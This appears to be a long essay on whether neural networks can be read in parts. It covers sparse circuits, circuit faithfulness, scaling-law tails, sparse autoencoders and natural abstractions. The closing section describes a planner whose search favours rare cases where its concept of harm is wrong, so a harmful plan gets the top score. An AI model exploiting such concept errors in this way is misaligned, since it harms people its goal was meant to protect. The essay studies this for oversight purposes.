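The post suggests that understanding requires something like a locally decodable code. Such a code lets a reader recover any single bit of a message by looking at a few places in the encoded version, even if part of it is damaged. If the reader may look at only two places, the encoded version has to grow exponentially with the length of the message. The post raises the possibility that understanding involves a similar tradeoff, so that a description can't be both short and easy to consult.

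That seems unlikely, because the extra length protects against damage, and a reader with an intact copy doesn't need that protection. A reader can find any bit of an undamaged list by looking in one place, and the list is no longer than the message. A compressed file can also be read in parts if a program compresses it in separate blocks and decodes only the relevant one, though this makes the file somewhat larger.

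A readable description can be shorter than the original. One commenter gives the example of a 2×2 matrix of weights, with 0.587785 and −0.809017 in the top row and 0.809017 and 0.587785 in the bottom row. The matrix rotates a point by 54 degrees (the comment says 36). "Rotate by 54 degrees" takes fewer bits than the four decimals and is more useful to a reader, but ZIP can't produce it because it only exploits repeated strings. The description also requires the reader to know what a rotation is, and nobody has comparable concepts for most of the numbers in an image network.

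### Rooms and cubicles

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is the classic account of systems that people can understand piece by piece. Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after several hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of temperature difference. The system is nearly decomposable if $r_{ij}$ is large for neighbours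 in the same room and below some small number $\varepsilon$ for cubicles in different rooms.

Each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short time. Over a long time, the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

In software, the rooms are modules, each of which people can understand from its own text and a short statement of what goes in and out. If the 5 million lines are divided into a thousand modules of equal size and a behaviour depends on ten of them, understanding it requires reading 50,000 lines, which takes 250 hours. Those ten modules form only 45 pairs that might interact, compared with almost 500,000 pairs among all thousand. Digital's engineers relied on this kind of reduction when they divided XCON's rules into modules.

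How much of a long program someone has to read depends on the question. To find out why the program counted an oak in a photograph as a palm tree, a reader can follow the modules that processed that photograph. To make sure that the program never mistakes a pedestrian for a palm tree, a reader has to check every module that could cause the mistake, or trust the short statements about the modules they skip. Safety engineers usually ask the second kind of question.

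Simon expected complex systems to come in parts because evolution should favour systems built from stable units. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. One builds stable units of ten pieces and combines those, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each piece added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

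Simon's argument doesn't apply well to neural networks. Training adjusts all the parameters together, and stopping halfway doesn't undo the progress already made. Human programmers do have reasons to build in parts, although Konrad Hinsen writes on his blog that the architecture Simon described isn't common in software.

Simon also notes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, even if they are common in nature. He warns that people might largely fail to understand important systems without this structure, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people have. He leaves open how far the world has this structure and how far people fail to notice systems that lack it.

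### Ten thousand weak cues

Object recognition may not have a program that can be read in parts. A perceptual system seems to weigh many weak cues at once, so most of its decisions may involve most of its parts. The 2011 winner of the ImageNet competition, which used half a million numbers per picture, worked roughly this way.

A simplified recogniser shows how much this matters. Suppose it decides whether a photograph shows a palm tree by a majority vote of $n$ independent cues, each of which is right with probability $p$. The average margin in favour of the right answer is $n(2p-1)$ votes, and chance shifts the margin by about $\sqrt{n}$ votes either way. The reliability of the vote depends on the ratio of the two:

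$$\frac{n(2p-1)}{\sqrt{n}} = (2p-1)\sqrt{n}$$

With 10,000 cues that are each right 51% of the time, the ratio is 2 and the vote is right about 98% of the time. Someone who has read 1% of the program knows 100 of the cues, for which the ratio is 0.2 and the vote is right only 58% of the time. That reader may understand all 100 cues perfectly and still have little idea what the program will do.

The thermometer example suggests a reply to the objection. Suppose the 10,000 cues fall into 20 groups of 500, with names like "feathery outline" and "ringed trunk", and each group's vote is right about 67% of the time. A reader can check the 20 subtotals for a photograph, see that the "ringed trunk" group misled the program, and read only that group's cues, which make up 5% of the text. The objection is therefore strongest if the cues don't form groups that people can name, or if the weight of one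 cue depends on many others. Settling whether this is so requires evidence, and the best evidence comes from trained systems whose inner workings researchers have analyzed.

### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Strong early evidence that parts of a network can be read came from InceptionV1, an image network that Google researchers presented in 2014. Some of its neurons detect curves, and each responds to curves facing a particular direction. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network builds these detectors (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). Neurons in the early layers respond to edges, later ones combine edges into lines, and the curve detectors combine lines and edges at angles that follow the curve.

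They then tested their explanation by writing the detectors themselves. One of them used a small Python program to fill in the weights of an empty network without copying them from the original. The program set the connections of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The hand-written detectors responded approximately as the original ones did to drawn curves of many sizes and directions. This part of a vision network therefore has a short description in which every piece has a name, and one can check the description by running it.

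The curve neurons are also grouped together. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Chelsea Voss and colleagues found in 2021 that all 30 curve-related features in one layer of InceptionV1 were in just one of the layer's four branches. A branch is a series of layers that temporarily receives no information from the branches beside it. Google's engineers designed the branches, and training grouped the curve features into one of them.

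The hand-written detectors didn't work well on colours and textures, which the learned ones handle. Curves are also among the simplest things an image network detects. A person writing a detector can work out from geometry how lines form a curve, but has no comparable rule for which curves, textures and surroundings make a palm tree. If an image network contains the weak cues and rare cases, they are probably in its later layers, which nobody has rebuilt by hand.

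### Networks with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train networks that are easier to take apart. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

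Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and channels that still does the task when everything else is frozen at its average value. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

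One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and people can name every step. An early layer computes two numbers for each piece of text. The first signals a quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

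Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and found that the model failed on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. People hope that reading a program will let them predict its mistakes on new inputs from its parts alone, as Gao and colleagues did here.

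Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues read only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a researcher-day. Reading a network with 10 million nonzero weights at nine connections a day would take over 4,000 person-years. Much of each day went on experiments to check the reading, which automation could speed up, but this is still much slower than reading 200 lines of Python an hour.

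The circuits are also poorly isolated from the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task beforehand. For more complex tasks, they report that concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also do other things.

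The tasks can't test the objection about weak cues, because Gao and colleagues designed them so that one cue decides the answer. In the quotation-mark task, the two versions of an example differ only in the opening mark. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum announcement, asked how the method would scale to things such as the high-level goals behind a system's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues say more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

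Gao's sparse and dense models learned the same domain and predicted it equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were 16 times smaller. This counts against the claim in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an earlier forum essay, that language models are hard to read because of the domain they learn, and that any other system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would be no simpler. A model's form makes a real difference to how readable it is, at least for small models. Nobody knows whether this holds for larger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes keeping sparse networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

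### Circuits that misdescribe the network

A reader who skips 99% of a program needs to know that the rest doesn't matter. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found that a small circuit doesn't guarantee this. He trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and that the circuits looked readable. He then used the same search to find a circuit for a nonsensical task, which was to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and to continue the same phrase with "when" if it was about a girl. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, continuing with "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

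Removing most of a network can therefore create behaviour that the network didn't have. Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed when the rest of the network was removed. One node picked out questions in its circuit, but in the complete network its activity didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.

Drori's clearest test uses sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", which should continue with "her". He searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first person's gender or the one opposite to the second person's. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first person. Of his 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that did well on the opposite-gender sentences. Many of these circuits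 used only the second person and were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences, so someone who fully understood one would still be mistaken about how the complete model works.

One of Drori's findings is close to the objection about weak cues. Suppose many nodes each push the model slightly towards the right answer. A circuit that keeps only a few of them produces a weak push, but language models rescale the total before the last step, which makes the weak push strong. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the complete network, the circuits had to be much larger to do equally well. Small circuits may therefore partly hide how many parts contribute to a decision, even one as simple as choosing "him" or "her".

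These results count against the method of finding circuits, but Drori says they have little bearing on sparse training itself. A commenter on his post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary restores whichever combination of removed nodes does the most harm. A circuit that passes is closer to being a module, because the rest of the network can't easily disrupt it. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from larger networks of about 416 million parameters, which suggest steps in formal mathematical proofs. At most 90% of their weights were zero, which leaves at least 40 million to read.

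### Names for single weights

If a network has readable parts, one should be able to say what an individual connection is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated the attempt. They remove one weight, record where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short Python function $f$ that describes those places. Let $E_0$ be the model's average prediction error, $E_\varnothing$ the error without the weight, and $E_f$ the error when the weight is present only where $f$ applies. The description is good if it recovers most of the weight's effect:

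$$\text{recovery}(f) = \frac{E_\varnothing - E_f}{E_\varnothing - E_0}$$

To pass, $f$ must recover at least 75% of the effect, the places where $f$ doesn't apply must recover at most 25%, and $f$ must apply to no more than half of the text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then repeated the test on ten fresh pieces of text and counted only the descriptions that passed reliably.

| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
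|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Some of the descriptions are clear. One weight matters at the words "import" and "from", which Python uses to load other code. A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero inputs, including separate ones for numbers of one, two and three digits.

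Most of the nonzero weights are still unlabelled parameters, though they are now divided into smaller parts. The share that have a meaning could be higher than measured, since the descriptions can refer only to nearby text and can't express something like "inside an unfinished quotation". Stronger language models also found meanings for more of the weights, by up to 30 percentage points in the less strict test. But these descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so a reader who knows that a weight matters at "import" doesn't yet know what the model does there.

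Ordinary networks may be less tangled than the table suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that circuits built from single neurons in dense language models are as sparse as those built from learned features. Other researchers had introduced learned features because neurons seemed too hard to read. But a sparse circuit can still be large, and Gao and colleagues mention earlier circuits of learned features with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

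A design that takes less compute keeps all the weights but lets few neurons respond at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any piece of text. They checked 20 neurons by hand and could name what each responded to, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. In an automatic test, a language model wrote a description of a neuron and used it to guess which new passages would activate that neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% for those of a dense model that predicted the stories equally well, where chance was 50%.

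After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce nearly all of that probability. Across 15 more examples, the median number of neurons needed was 12. These numbers are small partly because of the design, and the method switches off all the other neurons, so Drori's doubts apply here too.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained smaller, dense layers to imitate the sparse ones. Each dense neuron mixed the meanings of about 150 of the readable neurons. The dense version takes fewer bits to write down, but a reader would have to separate those meanings to understand what one of its neurons does.

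## Whether a shorter description can leave out the detail

The other reply to premise 4 is that people don't need to read all the parts. An abstraction drops most of the detail and keeps what a reader wants to know, and physics has a famous example. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and nobody could list where each one is and how fast it is moving. An engineer who wants to know whether a tank will burst can ignore all that and calculate the pressure $P$ from the number of molecules $N$, the temperature $T$ and the volume $V$:

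$$P = \frac{NkT}{V}$$

where $k$ is a constant of nature. The formula works because the differences between molecules average out. Random variation in the pressure is of the order of one part in $\sqrt{N}$, or about one part in 160 billion.

Many neuroscientists believe the brain has a similar mid-level description, short enough to communicate and good enough to work on complex tasks. Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy with a gas misleads them. Atoms of a gas are alike, so swapping two of them has no effect. Their past also stops mattering quickly, since each molecule in air collides billions of times a second. A brain cell may be unique, and it may still be affected by events as far back as the animal's birth. A trained network is like the brain in both respects. Swapping two of its weights generally changes what it computes, and a weight can still carry the effect of a photograph from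 early in training.

They grant that a lossy model can be useful, for example to predict eye movements for some practical purpose. But they deny that a compact model could do the task in a domain where the environment has no compact description. Their claim is about models that reproduce the task faithfully, and a reader may settle for a model that does less. The gas formula, for example, can't predict which molecule will hit the wall next.

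Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that all scientific models leave things out. They would ask how much a model explains about a particular phenomenon, and consider it a mistake to ask simply whether a network explains vision. There may be a short answer to what a recogniser usually does with palm trees, even if there is no short answer to whether it will ever miss a pedestrian.

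### A million rules

How much a short description misses depends on how the work is spread over the rules. Suppose a system has a million rules, each case calls for one of them, and the $k$-th most common rule applies in proportion to $k^{-s}$. Someone who knows the top $n$ rules can then account for this share of cases:

$$\text{coverage}(n) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^{-s}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1{,}000{,}000} k^{-s}}$$

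| Rules the reader knows | Importance $1/k$ | Importance $1/k^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 99.94% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99.994% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99.9995% |

If importance falls as $1/k^2$, about 60 rules cover 99% of cases, and the reply from abstraction succeeds. If it falls as $1/k$, covering 99% takes about 866,000 rules, and a reader who knows 100,000 will still lack the rule for one case in six. If each case needs five rules, drawn independently, that reader will know all five only 42% of the time.

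These figures count every case equally, but a rare case can matter more than a common one. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, whose essay in AI Frontiers compared terabytes of weights with a kilobyte of explanation, think losing such cases is the main drawback of compression. They write that much of a model's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule gets right, and that risks often arise in those cases. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that looking for an explanation leads people to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

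### Reading the tail off a scaling law

The exponent $s$ is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the rules. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, found an indirect way. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Let the $k$-th quantum be useful in proportion to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After a network has learned the first $n$, the part of its loss that further learning could remove comes from all the others:

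$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, a network with $N$ parameters learns a number of quanta proportional to $N$, so its loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. One can therefore read $\alpha$ off a plot of loss against network size.

For Pythia, a family of open language models, the exponent was 0.083. Michaud and colleagues left out the largest of the seven models because it didn't fit the trend. An exponent of 0.083 would give the quanta $s = 1.083$, which is close to the bad case. With a million rules, the top 1,000 would cover 66% of cases, and covering 99% would take about 760,000.

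Michaud and colleagues also looked for the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how training on each one would shift the model's parameters. They grouped tokens that would shift the parameters in similar directions, since predicting them probably relies on the same mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest group, size fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.24.

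If the exponent is 1.24, the top 1,000 of a million rules cover 86% of cases, and 330,000 cover 99%. But Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more. At 1.44, 14,000 rules would cover 99% of cases, little more than twice as many as XCON had. At 1.04, it would take about 820,000. The direct measurement is therefore compatible with both a rule book that a team could maintain and one that nobody could learn.

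The grouping also assumed that each token depends on a single quantum, an assumption the paper calls likely unrealistic. On most tokens, the loss improved at several network sizes, as if many quanta each helped a little. The paper describes its riskiest assumption as the idea that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta model to derive a formula for how network size and the amount of text jointly limit the loss, on the reasoning that repeated passes over the same text don't create new rare skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for the subtasks instead of assuming one, though in its version networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually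 underestimates how fast the loss falls with further training. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), the quanta that such methods find often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret. It adds that the model treats skills as independent, although many build on others.

Some evidence comes from outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) finds that the positions in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago follow a power law. But the power law describes how often positions come up, and one rule can cover a great many positions.

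A bigger problem is that a power law in the loss doesn't require a power law of skills. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) traces the power law in the loss to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the effect of more training data without any list of skills. They start from two properties of a text. Uncertainty about the next token, given the $n$ previous tokens, falls towards its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$, and the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart weakens as $n^{-\beta}$.

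In a training text of $P$ tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about $P^{-1/2}$. A network can therefore detect a real correlation only up to the distance $n^*$ at which the two are equal:

$$(n^*)^{-\beta} = P^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Putting $n^*$ into the first property gives a removable loss proportional to $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for children's stories and for Wikipedia articles. The slopes predicted from these values, with no other constants fitted, matched those of networks trained on each dataset.

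In this theory, more data helps because the network can use more of the preceding text. The long-range patterns could themselves be numerous and individually rare, so this doesn't rule out a heavy tail. But it makes the figure 1.083 much less convincing, because that figure depends on the quanta model being right. Both estimates for language are nearer to 1 than to 2, and the evidence supports little more than that. There is no comparable estimate for object recognition.

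### Replacing activations with named features

A more direct test is to replace part of a network with something people can name and see how much worse it gets. The part in question is the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. A sparse autoencoder, itself a small network, rewrites a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

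Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction called a feature, and the strengths $f_i$ are nearly all zero for any given text. A person or another language model names each feature by looking at the passages where it is active.

The blog Astral Codex Ten recalls the early excitement when researchers found a feature for "God" in an artificially simple model with 512 neurons, and says that this clarity was gone by 2024–2025. Work on larger dictionaries partly explains why. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

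Concepts that the training text mentioned more often were more likely to have their own feature. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary of about a billion features. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A heavy tail would produce this pattern, and this evidence doesn't depend on the slope of a scaling law.

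In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with approximations built from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the neurons in every layer of an 18-layer model with a total of 10 million features, but kept the original's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. On a varied set of texts, the new model's most likely next token matched the original's half the time. The same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features and got a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

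These dictionaries aren't short either. If each direction consists of 4,000 numbers, 34 million directions take 136 billion numbers, which is more than the total number of parameters in many language models. The features' names are much shorter. At 50 characters each, they would fill about 570,000 pages, which 100 people could read in five weeks. But a name only summarizes its feature, and someone who had read all the names still couldn't run them as a program.

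An incomplete dictionary can still be useful. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in answers about almost anything, so the feature's name did describe something the network uses. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts says that success stories are multiplying fast, although the field still faces scepticism and even dismissal.

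Hendrycks and Hiscott, who are sceptical, point out that Google DeepMind gave dictionaries a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results, including one test in which they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They also describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to do a particular task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. A description that holds only for the usual format leaves out some of the less common cases.

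Yet Hendrycks and Hiscott favour abstraction. They compare AI researchers to meteorologists, who don't follow every molecule in the air, and recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. They write in AI Frontiers that researchers can use it to strengthen or suppress characteristics such as honesty without knowing how the model's parts produce them. Their objection about edge cases applies here too. A pattern that tracks honesty in ordinary conversations may fail in an unusual one, and a reader can't tell when from the pattern itself. Representation engineering is easier to defend as a way to influence a model than as a description of what the model will do.

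### Natural abstractions

The most ambitious defence of abstraction is that the world itself determines which details can be left out. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposes that for most objects, a summary with few dimensions contains everything that matters far away from them. Someone planning a garden needs to know a palm tree's height and how much shade it casts, but not the position of every cell. He suggests that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. In a talk, Wentworth adds that something like this must be true fairly often, or science couldn't work the way it does.

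If Wentworth is right, each entry in a system's model of the world is short, but there could be any number of entries. In Mollica and Piantadosi's count, short entries for word meanings added up to about 1.5 megabytes. A million rare facts would still be a million facts even if they were all about natural objects. Wentworth has also since said that he relied too much on intuitions from physics when he assumed the summaries would have few dimensions.

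The hypothesis would help more with the missing labels. In his 2022 post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth concedes that a causal diagram is useful, and that such diagrams aren't meant to solve the problem of connecting their labels to objects in the world. But he claims that interpretability consists of exactly that connection. A programmer can write "tree" next to a variable, but checking that the variable reliably tracks trees is no easier than checking a neuron. He suggests that we may be lucky to have neural networks, because people aren't tempted to think they know what an unlabelled parameter means. If natural abstractions exist, many of a system's variables will at least correspond to something people have a word for.

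The evidence on convergence is mixed. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text by checking whether things close together in one were also close together in the other. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of the vision networks. But the resemblance reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and it isn't clear how much of the gap is noise. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same part of the same language model, changing nothing but the random seed. Only 30% of the features turned up in both. So at least some of what dictionaries find must come from the method rather than from a natural division of what the model has learned.

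Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, wants to use natural abstractions to build a model of the world that people can read and that is separate from any system that acts on it. He set out the plan in *Research Agenda* in September 2025. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, he writes that, setting aside a number of practical issues, he more or less knows how to learn the abstractions once someone has supplied the variables they are defined over, and how to deal with structures that change. He had done little work on turning the data into suitable variables. This is a serious gap for vision, because getting from 25 million colour values to variables like "trunk" and "frond" is most of the task.

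### Is the world to blame, or the matrices?

Another argument for projects like Ruthenis's starts from interpretability. Anyone who hopes to explain a network in higher-level terms must believe that it has a higher-level form. If it does, people could in principle write that form directly instead of training an opaque network and then trying to decipher it.

Even if a shorter description exists, it doesn't follow that anyone could find it. Many common networks can be converted into a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers, but the tree may be astronomically large, and a method that searched for such trees directly might never find it. The defenders have a partial answer in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function, which was still improving when a network replaced it. But the argument assumes a complete explanation, and a dictionary of features that explains part of a network's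 behaviour doesn't guarantee that the rest has a higher-level form.

A more pessimistic view is that the difficulty comes from the domain rather than the matrices, because any system that predicts human writing well must represent nearly everything people write about. On this view, matrices are even fairly convenient to study, since researchers can copy every number in a network, stop it at any step and rerun it, none of which they can do with a brain. People still looking for a readable alternative may be wasting effort better spent on existing networks.

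Gao's sparse models are evidence against the strong version of this view. So is superposition, in which one neuron helps represent many unrelated things, making networks harder to read than their subject requires. It seems more plausible that the domain sets a minimum difficulty and that present networks are some way above it, though nobody knows how far. If the tail is heavy, even the minimum may be too difficult for a reader who wants to know everything.

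### A readable core

One compromise is to give up on reading everything a system knows and to insist on reading what it is trying to do. Suppose a system consists of a world model $M$, which predicts what each plan would lead to, a goal $V$, which scores outcomes, and a procedure that picks the best plan:

$$\text{plan}^* = \arg\max_{\text{plan}} V(M(\text{plan}))$$

The procedure for choosing could be nearly as short as the four lines of chess search. $V$ might take a page. $M$ would hold the heavy tail, and people would leave most of it unread, as they do with an encyclopedia. This goes further than Byrnes's observation that the learning and inference algorithms of today's systems are already legible, because it requires the goal to be legible too.

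The best version of the store would consist of facts that people can look up one at a time. For example, a language system written in well-commented Python might include the line "penguins live in Antarctica". If someone changed "Antarctica" to "Canada", the system would put penguins into its poems about Canada and leave them out of those about Antarctica. Anyone could find this fact and know what changing it would do, even though the store would hold too many facts for anyone to read them all.

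The objection is that $V$ can only refer to outcomes in the terms that $M$ supplies. The goal "no pedestrian gets hurt" is easy to read, but in the program the word "pedestrian" points to an entry in the world model, so the goal's meaning depends on what that entry responds to. Girard-Satabin and colleagues found no exact characterisation of a pedestrian that could replace the word. If recognising pedestrians takes 10,000 weak cues, the goal contains those cues too. Wentworth's hypothesis makes this dependence explicit by treating natural concepts as the things people care about, and hence as the inputs to human values.

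He would see this as a reason for hope. If the system's concept of a pedestrian is nearly the same as ours, people need to find and check only the few entries that the goal mentions, however large the rest of the store is. But "nearly the same" may not be enough when a planner searches for high scores, because the search may favor unusual cases where the concept is wrong, which ordinary use rarely reaches. If the entry misclassifies only one plan in a million, a planner that compares a billion plans will encounter about a thousand misclassified plans, and a harmful one wrongly classified as harmless can get the highest score.

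How serious this is depends on the goal. "Stay below 50 kilometres an hour" refers to one number from a sensor, so people can read it without opening the store, and engineers may be able to prove that the system obeys it. No sensor measures the difference between advising a person and manipulating one, which Byrnes had in mind. A reader would have to work out what the system counts as manipulation, and that entry in the store depends on much of what the system has learned about people.
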